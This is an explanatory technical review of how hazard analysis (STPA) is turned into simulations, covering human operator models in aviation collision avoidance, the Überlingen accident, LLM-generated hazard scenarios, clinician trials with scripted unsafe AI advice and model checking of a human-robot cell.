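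The analysts then ask what the planner's process model must contain for this to happen, and why. One answer is that the model shows a clear path because all the sensor feeds are late by the same amount. The feeds still agree, so comparing them reveals no error. This cause adds two parameters, the length of the delay and the type of sensor. The analysts reverse the mistaken belief to get the pass criterion, so the shuttle passes if its model shows the obstacle. From 12 control actions, the team derived 70 unsafe control actions, 250 parameters and more than 3,000 scenarios.

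*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* extends the method from the machine's process model to the mental model of a safety driver, who sits in a prototype of a highly automated vehicle to take over if necessary. In the main example, the automation is off and the vehicle is approaching a lower speed limit, but the driver does not brake. The status light wrongly shows that the automation is on, so the driver believes that it is on and will slow the vehicle.

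To reproduce this cause in the test, engineers inject code that turns the status light on while the automation is off. The framework's term for such an intervention is "stimulating point". The vehicle is travelling at 50 miles per hour, 50 metres before a sign for a 30-mile-per-hour limit, so at that speed it reaches the sign in 2.2 seconds. To pass the test, the driver must not believe that the automation is on, that it will slow the vehicle, or that the status light is correct.

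A computer cannot observe any of these beliefs. To search this scenario automatically, analysts would have to add a measurable failure condition, such as the vehicle passing the sign at more than 30 miles per hour. The criteria are also hard for the driver to meet, because the driver has no reason to doubt the light unless something else contradicts it. A failed test would therefore be stronger evidence of a problem with the display than with the driver.

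The framework also excludes surrounding conditions that might affect the driver's decision, such as another vehicle following closely. This isolates the effect of the false light, but the test cannot reveal a danger that arises when a false light and a tailgating car occur together. To find such a danger, a search would need to vary both.

The method produced 635 scenarios for the safety driver, of which 276 concern the brake pedal and 124 the steering wheel. Both Warwick accounts give evidence that the translation works at scale on real projects, but neither reports how many scenarios ended in a hazard.

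*Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) uses criteria that a computer can check. A person at a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals supervises an automated lane change. The lane markings disappear, and the system asks the driver to take over. Taking more than 1.77 seconds to do so counts as misuse, but the run counts as hazardous only if the car leaves its lane. Because the two are judged separately, the test can show that some late responses do no harm.

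### False assumptions and bad timing

The Warwick method starts from a controller's mistaken belief, whereas Innes, Ireland and colleagues start from an assumption made by the designers. Their example in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* comes from conventional automation. A unit locks a car's doors while the car is moving and unlocks them when it stops. The unit cannot sense movement directly, so it relies on pulses from the wheels.

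The team wrote the design as a chain of logical statements. The car is moving if and only if its wheels are turning, the wheels are turning if and only if the sensor sends pulses, and so on up to the locked doors. A logic program then proves that the doors are locked exactly when the car is moving. The proof depends on three assumptions, and denying each in turn produces an abstract loss scenario. Two of the scenarios are component failures, one in the pulse signal and one in the lock signal. In the third, the car moves while its wheels are still.

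The team could not tell from logic alone whether this third case is physically possible, so they used CARLA, a driving simulator that models friction, torque and other physical effects, and explored eight such quantities. The assumption failed when the car was moving and road friction dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 or less. The car skidded with its wheels stopped, a state in which the unit would unlock the doors. The automatic brake controller on a landing aircraft has the same kind of flaw.

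This case shows how a simulator can reveal a cause missing from the hazard analysis. The logical model contains only moving cars and turning wheels, and nobody had added skidding to it. But the team chose the eight quantities and connected them to the logical statements by hand, and they included friction because they understood the problem. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and an engineer still has to judge whether each scenario is feasible. The logic also ignores delays, so it could not express a hazard such as UCA-1.

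*Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA* (Canny, 2026), from MathWorks, which sells simulation software, uses a fictional helicopter mode as an example about timing. The "Level Cruise Mode" limits how quickly the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor, can change the helicopter's attitude. This gives a smoother ride and reduces wear on parts. The helicopter must be in level flight before the pilot permits the mode, which then starts five seconds later.

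The simulation shows how the unsafe control action can happen. An analyst might otherwise dismiss it, because no sensible pilot would permit the mode when the helicopter is not level. In the simulation, the pilot permits the mode in level flight, but a gust of wind strikes during the five-second delay before the mode starts. The helicopter is no longer level when the mode starts, and the mode limits the controls just when the pilot needs them. The design relies on the pilot to turn the mode off.

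In this example, the simulation helped in writing the loss scenario, whereas at Warwick the loss scenario came first. Canny shows a single hand-made test case. To turn it into a search, an analyst would vary the gust's strength and when it hits during the delay, and would define a numerical measure of the hazard, "undesirable handling qualities". Canny describes MathWorks as a tool vendor that is early in its use of STPA and has no expert practitioners. The example shows that the approach is workable, but not how well it performs on a real helicopter.

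### Language models as a source of scenarios

All of these methods depend on people to write the unsafe control actions and their causes, which takes a long time. Large language models can produce such lists in minutes. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave the model GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel braking system, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then labelled each result:

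| Result | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The result in the second row is much too favourable because the prompt included hazards from other examples in the STPA handbook, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant. Of the 50 loss scenarios, 22 concerned hazards from these other systems, and the reviewers labelled all 22 correct and useful. One was a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. Excluding these 22 leaves 27 correct and useful scenarios out of the 50, or 54%. That is close to the results of earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, which found that about half of the outputs or fewer were correct.

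The five loss scenarios that Raeisdanaei and colleagues print also all involve something breaking or malfunctioning, such as an autopilot or a wing, so none shows the kind of accident that older methods miss. The study counts how many of the model's suggestions were good, but not how many important ones the model missed. The second number matters more for a hazard analysis, because an engineer can delete a poor suggestion but may never notice a missing one. They acknowledge that the case study is small and that the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

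Another approach bases scenarios on records of real events. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) presents HaGen, a tool built around the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports. The user names an outcome, such as an emergency landing. The language model then lists factors, such as icing, darkness and a communication breakdown, and writes a story that connects them. The tool also shows the most similar real reports for an analyst to compare.

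The team tested three small models from 2024 in 12 configurations, each with 200 attempts. They measured how often the output was invalid, for instance because it described the wrong outcome. They also measured how much the factors differed from those in the closest of 1,993 reports they had set aside, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (none in common). The model Llama produced invalid output in 4% of attempts without example reports and 13% with three. But the examples improved realism, reducing the average difference from 0.80 to 0.54, and the team chose that version. Further training on 1,000 reports made most configurations worse, with up to 98% of the output invalid.

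The language model selected factors about as well as older search methods did, and all of them beat random choice. The team therefore built a second version, HaGen+, in which one of the older methods selects the factors and the language model writes only the story. This removed the invalid output and made story quality much more consistent.

HaGen+ gives higher scores to combinations of causes that have precedents. For each size of combination, it computes the share that has occurred at least once with the given outcome, then adds the shares. Suppose a scenario has three causes. Each has occurred with the outcome, as have two of the three possible pairs, but the full set has not. The score is 3/3 + 2/3 + 0/1, or about 1.67. The tool can therefore propose a new combination of familiar causes, but the search tends to avoid a cause that has never appeared with the outcome, because it adds nothing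 to the score.

The measure of realism has the same bias, because it gives higher scores to scenarios that resemble past reports. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can be plausible without resembling any of them, and no experts rated the results. Voluntary reports also over-represent events that people noticed and survived. To keep the prompts short, the tool also omits the data fields for a second aircraft, so it is poorly suited to studying collision avoidance, which involves encounters between two aircraft.

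Experts still have to review each scenario, judge how severe it is and decide whether to add it to the official list of hazards. If they want to simulate it, they also have to do the whole translation into a simulation, since a story about icing and a communication breakdown doesn't specify a failure condition or ranges of values. Both studies used models far weaker than those available in late 2026, so current tools probably make fewer errors. Even with stronger models, the way these studies measured success would not show how many important hazards such tools miss.

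The tool can also introduce hazards into the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs STPA. The hazards it identifies include a call to the model that nobody logs and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the results. If either caused the analysis to leave something out, the simulation would leave it out too, and a search that found no failures would look like evidence that the system is safe.

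### What the simulation leaves out

Analysts often drop part of a hazard analysis before any simulation begins. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) found 317 unsafe control actions for electric aircraft that take off vertically. To keep the work manageable, the study looked for the causes of only the 110 with the highest priority. The other 207 have no loss scenarios, so they provide no disturbances to inject into a simulation. Harkleroad (2013), in a report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found that the breadth and depth of an STPA also depend on the information, expertise and resources available.

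A high coverage figure can hide gaps in the hazard analysis. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) combines STPA with two other methods to set up 1,880 simulations of a car that swerves to avoid a collision at a T-junction. It reports 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and parameters, but these are percentages of what the analysis had named. The simulations varied three parameters (speed, time to collision and road friction).

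They had planned for an intermediate response, in which the car can no longer avoid the collision but can still reduce the damage. Their simulations showed that this response applies in only 1.9% of the feasible parameter space, a finding that was not in the hazard analysis.

Analysts can also make each part of the search problem broader than the list of loss scenarios. Huck and colleagues let the simulated worker take actions in any physically possible order, so *B* includes mistakes that no analyst described. CARLA added the physics of skidding to *M*. Analysts can broaden *U* by adding a limit on acceleration, because a simulation that checks only separation would count a violent maneuver as a success. The near mid-air collision over Japan injured people although the aircraft did not collide, and IATA and EUROCONTROL list excessive g-loads among the things to monitor when crews respond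 to advisories.

Broadening the ranges does not help when the simulation's model of a person is too narrow. If the simulation models the crew in UCA-1 only as a response delay and an acceleration, a search can try every combination of the two, but the crew will receive an advisory in all of them. According to IATA and EUROCONTROL, some aircraft fly in European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic alerts only. Their crews get no resolution advisory, so they have no response delay for the search to vary.

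## What stands in for the human operator

A simulation can show a danger only if its human model can behave in the way that causes that danger. If the simulated crew always responds after five seconds and the analysts have set N at eight, the late descent in UCA-1 never occurs, however many encounters the simulation runs.

Human models range from a single rule to a real person at the controls:

| Human model | What goes in | What comes out | Failures it cannot produce |
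|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The advisory | The same response after the same delay | Late, weak or wrong responses |
| Probability distribution | The advisory and a few conditions, such as altitude | A response that varies from run to run, or none | Mistakes that come from a particular belief or conversation |
| Agent with beliefs and work habits | What the person sees and hears, and their tools and procedures | A sequence of activities, each of which takes time | Mistakes outside the rules its builders wrote |
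| Model learned from records | Recorded situations and what people did in them | A predicted action for each new situation | Behaviour missing from the records |
| Real operator in a simulator | Displays, alarms and colleagues' remarks | The person's own decisions | Rare behaviour that a small sample misses, and effects of real danger |

Each step down the table takes more work and needs more evidence about how people behave.

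### A fixed rule

Many stress tests use the five-second delay from the standard pilot response, a fixed rule from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Because this simulated pilot always obeys, any failure must come from the encounter, the equipment or the advisory logic. For example, two aircraft may fly level until about ten seconds before they pass, when one starts to climb and the other to descend, leaving too little time for even an obedient crew.

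Real crews sometimes ignore advisories. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, describes how validation studies usually allow for this. Analysts simulate every encounter with both crews obeying, simulate it again with only one crew obeying, and combine the results using the probability *R* that a crew responds:

P = R × P(both obey) + (1 − R) × P(one obeys)

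The formula leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. Stroeve's figures, which cover encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted, can be used to estimate how much this omission matters. When both aircraft carry TCAS, and they turn as well as change their vertical rate, 0.39% of encounters still end in a near mid-air collision if both crews obey and 3.33% if only one does. With *R* at 0.9, the formula gives 0.69%.

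Now suppose that each crew independently ignores its advisories 10% of the time. Both crews obey in 81% of encounters, one obeys in 18%, and neither obeys in 1%. When neither obeys, nothing prevents the near mid-air collision, so the total is:

0.81 × 0.39% + 0.18 × 3.33% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.92%

This is almost three times the formula's result, and more than half of it comes from the encounters the formula leaves out.

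A fixed rule can also produce a failure that real people might avoid. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve (2025) simulated drones whose remote pilots follow guidance from ACAS Xu. Two drones flew at the same speed on courses 45 degrees apart. The simulated pilot of one drone turned away whenever the guidance required it, then back towards the planned course as soon as the guidance allowed, so the drone never got past the other one. Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which processes keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks.

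Stroeve notes that the rule for turning back contributed to the livelock. A real pilot might notice the pattern after a few turns and pass behind the other drone. The simulation therefore shows a weakness in the guidance when pilots follow it strictly, but it does not show how often real pilots would get stuck.

### A response drawn from a probability distribution

A more realistic model lets the crew's response vary from run to run. The analysts then need to know how much real crews vary. Stroeve's 2023 paper draws on four sets of data:

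| Data | Size | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories to climb or descend near 20 large US airports, 2008–2016, received by radar | 80,955 encounters | Crews responded to 62%, not counting parallel approaches |
| Advisories in European airspace, received by radar | 1,176 advisories | Eight seconds after a first advisory, 10% of crews had not followed it or had done the opposite (27% for advisories to climb or descend) |
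| Survey of pilots in 95 countries | 3,800 pilots | Crews did not follow about 11% of advisories |
| Flight recordings from four European airlines, 2002–2004 | 79 advisories | The average delay was close to five seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds |

These sources help with different parts of the model. The timing has to come from onboard recorders, because the radar data arrive only about every four seconds, which is too coarse to measure a five-second delay. The radar data are better for showing how response rates depend on the situation, because the recorders cover only 79 advisories. In the survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft and decided for themselves.

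*Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot model of this kind. It is part of CAVEAT, a simulation tool that the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the company everis developed for Eurocontrol. Thirteen probabilities determine whether the pilot responds. Eight apply to first advisories and depend on three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's vertical direction. Four apply to later advisories and depend partly on whether the pilot followed the previous one. The last applies to the message that the conflict is over.

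If the pilot responds, the model draws the delay and the acceleration from lognormal distributions, which exclude negative values and allow occasional very high ones. In Stroeve's 2023 simulations, the delay in responding to a first advisory was 2.5 seconds plus a random time with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. With these numbers, about one response in 80 takes longer than ten seconds, and about one in 5,500 takes longer than 18.

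In the loss scenario for UCA-1, the crew takes 18 seconds because it is watching the wrong aircraft. Long delays might be common in that situation, but the model spreads its few slow responses randomly across all encounters. It also assumes that the pilot's awareness of the situation updates instantly and without error, so it can produce the delay in UCA-1 but not the mistaken belief that caused it. The model may also overstate how hard pilots maneuver. Most of the recorded accelerations were below the standard 0.25 g, but the simulations used 0.25 g as the average.

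### TCAS II against ACAS Xa

Stroeve used CAVEAT to compare TCAS II, which airliners carry today, with a development version of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant for airliners. Both are conventional automation, although Stroeve likens the optimisation behind ACAS Xa to reinforcement learning.

The main experiment used four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without any advisory. In one set the aircraft flew straight, in another at least one turned, in a third at least one changed its vertical rate, and the fourth combined turns with vertical changes. Both aircraft always carried the same system. Each encounter ran 20 times with different random errors in the altimeters and other sensors, giving a million runs per set.

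Stroeve compared the standard pilot with three whose responses vary in delay and strength. One of the three always responds, and the other two have a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory. Of those two, the "stubborn" pilot sticks to that first decision, while the pilot who reconsiders decides again at each new advisory. The table gives the number of near mid-air collisions that remained per 10,000 encounters.

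| Encounters | System | Standard pilots | Always respond, timing varies | Reconsider | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | TCAS II | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12 | 111 |
| | ACAS Xa | 0 | 0 | 14 | 103 |
| Turns | TCAS II | 21 | 23 | 39 | 134 |
| | ACAS Xa | 0.5 | 3 | 31 | 119 |
| Vertical changes | TCAS II | 18 | 23 | 47 | 163 |
| | ACAS Xa | 16 | 21 | 43 | 154 |
| Turns and vertical changes | TCAS II | 39 | 46 | 76 | 195 |
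| | ACAS Xa | 34 | 49 | 95 | 211 |

The choice of pilot model generally affected the number of near mid-air collisions far more than the choice of system. In the hardest encounters, which combine turns and vertical changes, switching from TCAS II to ACAS Xa with standard pilots prevented five near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. Replacing the standard pilots with stubborn ones added 156 with TCAS II and 177 with ACAS Xa. In these encounters, ACAS Xa did better than TCAS II with standard pilots but worse with all three variable pilot models.

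Encounters with only turns are a partial exception. In these encounters, with standard pilots, ACAS Xa prevented nearly all the near mid-air collisions that TCAS II did not prevent. This effect was larger than that of varying the pilots' timing.

Some of the pilot effect follows from the assumptions. If each crew has a 10% chance of never responding, neither responds in 1% of encounters, so at least 100 per 10,000 end badly whatever system is fitted. At the 38% non-response rate in the US data, neither crew would respond in 14% of encounters, assuming the two crews act independently. But most recorded advisories do not involve aircraft about to collide, and crews might respond more often when a collision is imminent. In the European data, crews also follow later advisories better than first ones, so the stubborn pilot is too pessimistic as a general model.

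The other main finding is that conventional estimates of near mid-air collisions are often too low, even when the pilots behave perfectly. The usual method simulates each encounter once with accurate altimeters, then adds a random altitude error to the final vertical separation. Even a small altimeter error can change which advisory the system issues, but this method assumes that it makes only a small difference to the outcome.

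In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft with TCAS II were flying level, one 84 feet above the other. With accurate altimeters, the upper aircraft climbed, the lower one descended, and they passed 684 feet apart. In one run with sensor errors, TCAS II told the upper aircraft to descend and the lower one to climb, so they crossed altitudes and passed 516 feet apart. In another example, with ACAS Xa and only one crew responding, sensor errors turned a separation of 1,376 feet into a near mid-air collision.

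In the three sets of encounters with turns or vertical changes, the usual method gave estimates 5% to 7% below those from direct simulation for TCAS II and 9% to 39% below for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa using such estimates, which would have made it less robust to the errors the estimates missed. The experiments do not test that explanation.

A slow response can also be worse than none. In one encounter with ACAS Xa, two descending aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both crews gave the standard response, and 450 feet apart when one crew did nothing. With a slow response, that crew was just beginning to level off when the system reversed its advice and told it to descend. The other aircraft had been told to climb, and the two came within near mid-air collision range. A simulation in which pilots respond either perfectly or not at all would miss this case.

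The study does not establish which system is safer, because all the encounters took place around 12,000 feet and Stroeve drew their features evenly from set ranges, not in the proportions found in real airspace. Earlier validation studies with more realistic encounters found ACAS Xa safer overall. One estimated the benefit at 16% to 24% when pilots follow the advisories and 47% when one pilot does not. Stroeve's study provides stronger evidence that pilot behaviour matters more than the choice of system, because this result holds across most of the encounters and pilot models.

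### The collision over Überlingen

The first version of CAVEAT left out air traffic control, so it could not have reproduced the collision over Überlingen. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were approaching the same point over southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet and controlled by the Zurich air traffic control centre.

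Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one was on a break, so the other was handling two workstations. Because of maintenance work, the radar display was not showing visual conflict warnings. The telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also out of service. The controller was busy with a delayed flight into Friedrichshafen and could not reach the airport by phone. In Karlsruhe, another controller saw the two aircraft converging and tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

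According to *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013), the controller should have acted by the time the aircraft were 20 nautical miles apart. The controller noticed the conflict about a minute later and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet.

Seven seconds later, as the Tupolev was starting down, TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an advisory to descend to the Boeing's crew. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had no display of the TCAS advisories, then repeated the instruction to descend, and the crew continued down. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and also descended. The aircraft collided just below 35,000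 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS had coordinated its two advisories correctly, and the controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger came from combining the advisories with the instruction. The rules for crews in such a conflict were less clear than they are now, and German investigators found them incomplete and partly contradictory. A pilot model with a 10% chance of ignoring an advisory might happen to produce the same flight paths. But it could not show that the crew descended because a controller had told it to, or that a working telephone might have prevented the conflict.

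### NASA's Brahms model

NASA researchers used the accident to test Brahms, a system for simulating how people work with each other and with their tools. *Simulating Cognitive Complexity in Work Systems* (Clancey, 2014) describes the resulting Brahms Generalized Überlingen Model, which represents pilots, controllers, aircraft, radar, telephones and alert systems separately. Each has its own state and rules for behaving in different situations, and the model simulates how they interact.

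A simulated person in Brahms acts on beliefs, which may be incomplete or wrong. Some rules specify what the person does when holding certain beliefs, and others specify what the person concludes. A controller who has not looked at the radar display does not know that two aircraft are converging, even though the simulated radar has detected them. Work is also modeled as activities that take time. A Brahms agent has to look at the display, read it and infer that there is a problem, whereas a simpler model might have a single step called "determine the altitude". A radio call that interrupts these activities delays the inference.

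The model also includes procedures, but the agents do not have to follow them. Analysts can set a pilot to obey or ignore TCAS. They can also disconnect the telephones, send a controller on a break or make a flight depart late. The accident is therefore only one of many possible configurations, which also include normal operations.

Activity durations vary at random, so runs with the same configuration can end differently. Clancey and colleagues ran the Überlingen configuration ten times. In run 8, much as in the real accident, the controller told the Tupolev to descend just before TCAS issued its advisories. The aircraft crossed with less than 50 feet of vertical separation, which the researchers counted as a collision. In run 4, TCAS again issued the Boeing a descend advisory, but the aircraft crossed more than 100 feet apart.

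In run 6, the controller did not tell the Tupolev's crew to descend until after the TCAS advisory, which the crew ignored. The aircraft crossed more than 600 feet apart. In run 1, the controller intervened earlier. The Tupolev was already descending when TCAS assessed the situation, so TCAS issued the Boeing an advisory to climb.

A difference of a few seconds could change the outcome. Intervention by the controller was most dangerous just before the advisory, because TCAS takes no account of what people are saying or deciding. Neither ignoring TCAS (as in run 6) nor an instruction from the controller to descend always led to a collision. Clancey reports that none of the team's earlier Brahms models, built over two decades, had been so sensitive to timing.

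The model also showed how the controller's workload grew. People had come to rely on the automatic conflict warning, and without it or the telephones, a routine set of flights became too much for one person. The controller had to remember several interrupted tasks and return to each at the right point. A model that represents the controller only as a delay can't show these interruptions because it doesn't include the controller's tasks.

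Ten runs can show that an outcome is possible but give only a rough idea of how likely it is. The researchers also worked mostly from published accident reports, without observing the Zurich centre, so many of the timings and habits in the model are informed guesses. They list improvements the model needs, including a way to represent emotional and physiological states, because its agents can be overloaded but can't panic. They also modified the Brahms software so that automated verification tools could check its models.

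### A model learned from recorded behaviour

Instead of writing the rules by hand, researchers can train a model on records of what people did. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, survey such methods for simulated drivers. The simplest is behaviour cloning. The training data are *N* pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a human driver took in it. Training adjusts a policy π, which maps situations to actions, to make its average error as small as possible:

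L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the predicted action is from the recorded one. In a driving model, the situation might include the positions of nearby cars, and the action might be a steering angle and a braking force.

The choice of loss ℓ can stop the model from reproducing the behaviour that analysts are looking for. Suppose that half of the crews respond after three seconds and half after seven, in situations that look identical in the data. If ℓ is the squared error, the best single prediction is five seconds. The trained model then never produces a response of three or seven seconds, and is no better than the fixed rule. To avoid this, the model has to predict a distribution of responses and sample from it.

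Rahmani and colleagues explain why researchers want learned driver models. Hand-written rules for following another car or changing lanes reproduce overall traffic patterns well, but the variety of individual drivers poorly. Unlike a replayed recording, which stays the same whatever the other cars do, a learned model can also react to the system under test if it receives updated observations at every step.

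But a driver model learned from data can be unreliable in the hazardous situations that the simulation is meant to find. A small error takes it into a situation slightly different from those in its training data, where its next error may be larger. Near-collisions are rare in ordinary driving records, so the model has few examples of how people behave in them. Records from before a new system was introduced also cannot show how people will behave once they have come to rely on it. The survey leaves out methods that model the handover of control between a driver and the automation, although the handover is critical in many systems that humans and AI control jointly.

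In aviation, researchers used the US radar data to build a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, that predicts whether a pilot will respond to an advisory. Stroeve and colleagues report that the strongest predictors were whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction and whether it was on a parallel approach. The network still uses the standard delay and acceleration for pilots who do respond. It also cannot capture why a pilot ignored an advisory, because radar does not record what the crew saw or said.

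### Trials with real people

When no records exist, analysts have to ask people or observe them. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein, 2022) is about the milliAmpere2, a small self-driving passenger ferry developed in Norway. An operator in a shore control centre would supervise the ferry and take over in difficult situations. The assessment used a two-hour online workshop with 12 participants, including mariners, engineers and designers. None was working as an operator at such a centre, because no centre for autonomous ships was yet in operation.

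The participants worked through one scenario, in which a partly submerged log blocks the ferry's path. The ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the operator, who can switch to manual control and steer with a joystick. The participants used a timeline of events and simulator screenshots to ask at each step what could go wrong, what the operator would want to do and how the operator might misunderstand the display. They found that the centre had gaps in its procedures, no clear policy for alarms and no emergency plan. They also concluded that the AI system needed to explain its behaviour better.

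Nobody in the workshop had to take over the ferry, so the study produced no response times or error rates. It shows how people expect the work to go, which Hoem and colleagues distinguish from how operators actually do it. Analysts can use the results to help decide what to include in a human model, such as an operator who does not realise that the ferry has handed over control, but not to estimate how often that would happen.

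To find out, researchers need to observe people making the decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the physician could change their doses. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

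The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. Each physician received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were far too high or too low. There were 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% reported for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts cases in which the physician only asked for a senior opinion. Going by the 83% figure, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

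In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. The nurse persuaded two of the 38 physicians, both junior, to accept unsafe advice they had initially rejected. A simulation that models only the physician and the AI system could not produce this failure.

The researchers also tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations, compared with 704 when it was safe. They did not clearly look more at the explanations shown beside the advice, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference. This is a reason not to assume, when modelling a human operator, that an explanation will help the person catch an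 error.

Analysts can calibrate a model by setting its probabilities to match such observed rates. A simple model of the physician would stop an unsafe recommendation with probability 0.83 and a safe one with probability 0.29. The 95% confidence interval for the first number is 0.75 to 0.91, so a careful analyst would run the simulation at both ends. The share of unsafe recommendations that get through would then vary from 9% to 25%.

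The calibrated model can still give misleading results in other conditions. Suppose 1% of an AI system's recommendations are unsafe, instead of a third as in the trial. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the simulated physician would let through 17 of the 100 unsafe ones and stop 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones, or about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one stopped. Real physicians would probably tire of this and stop fewer recommendations of both kinds. If so, the model would underestimate how much unsafe advice gets through.

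Other features of the trial probably made unsafe advice easier to catch. The physicians had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. Festor and colleagues note that their unsafe doses were extreme, which could have made physicians more likely to stop them. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026), a commentary without new data, argues that a simulated AI system should have the delays, expressions of uncertainty and errors of real clinical systems. It recommends exposing clinicians to AI errors in simulation and studying how their trust changes.

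Small samples also miss rare behaviour. If one physician in 100 would do something dangerous, a random sample of 38 has about a 68% chance of including no such person. Each physician in Festor and colleagues' study took about an hour to complete six trials, whereas Stroeve's desktop computer simulated 50,000 TCAS encounters in ten minutes. Trials with people are therefore too slow to search many combinations of conditions, but they can supply response rates for a faster model. They can also test the failures that model finds, by putting real operators into those scenarios and checking whether they respond as predicted.

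## Checking a simple model exhaustively before simulating in detail

Any method that relies on samples can miss a rare danger, whether it samples physicians or simulated runs. The alternative is to model the system simply enough that a computer can check everything the model can do. A simple model of a robot cell might record only whether the worker is at the robot and whether the robot is running. It leaves out how fast the worker walks, how long the robot takes to stop and how hard the two would collide. A detailed simulation includes all of this but runs too slowly to try every possibility.

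In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) search a simple model completely for sequences of events that might be dangerous, then simulate only those sequences in detail. This saves a lot of computing. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, a thesis that covers the same experiments, Huck (2024) counts 17,441 possible sequences of worker actions in one small cell. Searching the simple model took at most a second. The team's simulator needed about 30 minutes for 500 runs, so simulating each sequence once would take more than 17 hours, and each would need further runs at different walking speeds.

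### A worker, a robot and an override button

In this cell, a worker fetches a part from a storage table, places it in front of a robot, walks back to a control panel and starts the robot. A laser scanner monitors the area around the robot and stops the robot when the worker steps inside. The worker can also start the robot in an override mode, which switches off this protection so that the worker can inspect the job up close.

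The researchers deliberately built two flaws into the cell. The robot takes some time to stop after the worker enters the scanner zone, and the override button removes the protection altogether. They acknowledge that a real cell would be unlikely to have such a button.

The model represents the worker and the robot as two state machines, each a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. The worker's events include walking between areas, picking up and putting down the part, and pressing buttons. The robot can be idle, running normally or running with the override on. Variables record where the part is, whether the worker is in the scanner zone, whether the worker is in the space shared with the robot (*W*) and whether the robot is running (*R*). Conditions on the events rule out impossible actions. For example, the worker can put down the part only while holding it. A button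 press is an event in both machines and changes both at once.

Another small state machine represents the safety requirement. It has one safe state and one unsafe state, and it can move to the unsafe state when:

R = 1 and W = 1

The model therefore counts a collision whenever the worker is in the shared space while the robot is running, even if they are not close to touching. It also contains no durations. Stepping into the scanner zone makes a safety stop possible, but the model does not specify how soon the stop happens, so the search has to consider cases in which the worker reaches the robot before it stops.

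Both choices are deliberately pessimistic. They produce false alarms, which the simulation can later filter out. Missing a hazard is worse, because a sequence that the simple model wrongly classifies as safe is never simulated.

### Collecting every unsafe sequence

To find the unsafe sequences, Huck and colleagues used an algorithm from supervisory control theory that engineers normally use to design safe controllers. An engineer marks the states that the system should be able to reach, such as a finished job. The algorithm combines the state machines and repeatedly deletes states that have no path to a marked one, until every remaining state has such a path. The result keeps every behaviour that can still end in a marked state, and it specifies which events the controller should allow.

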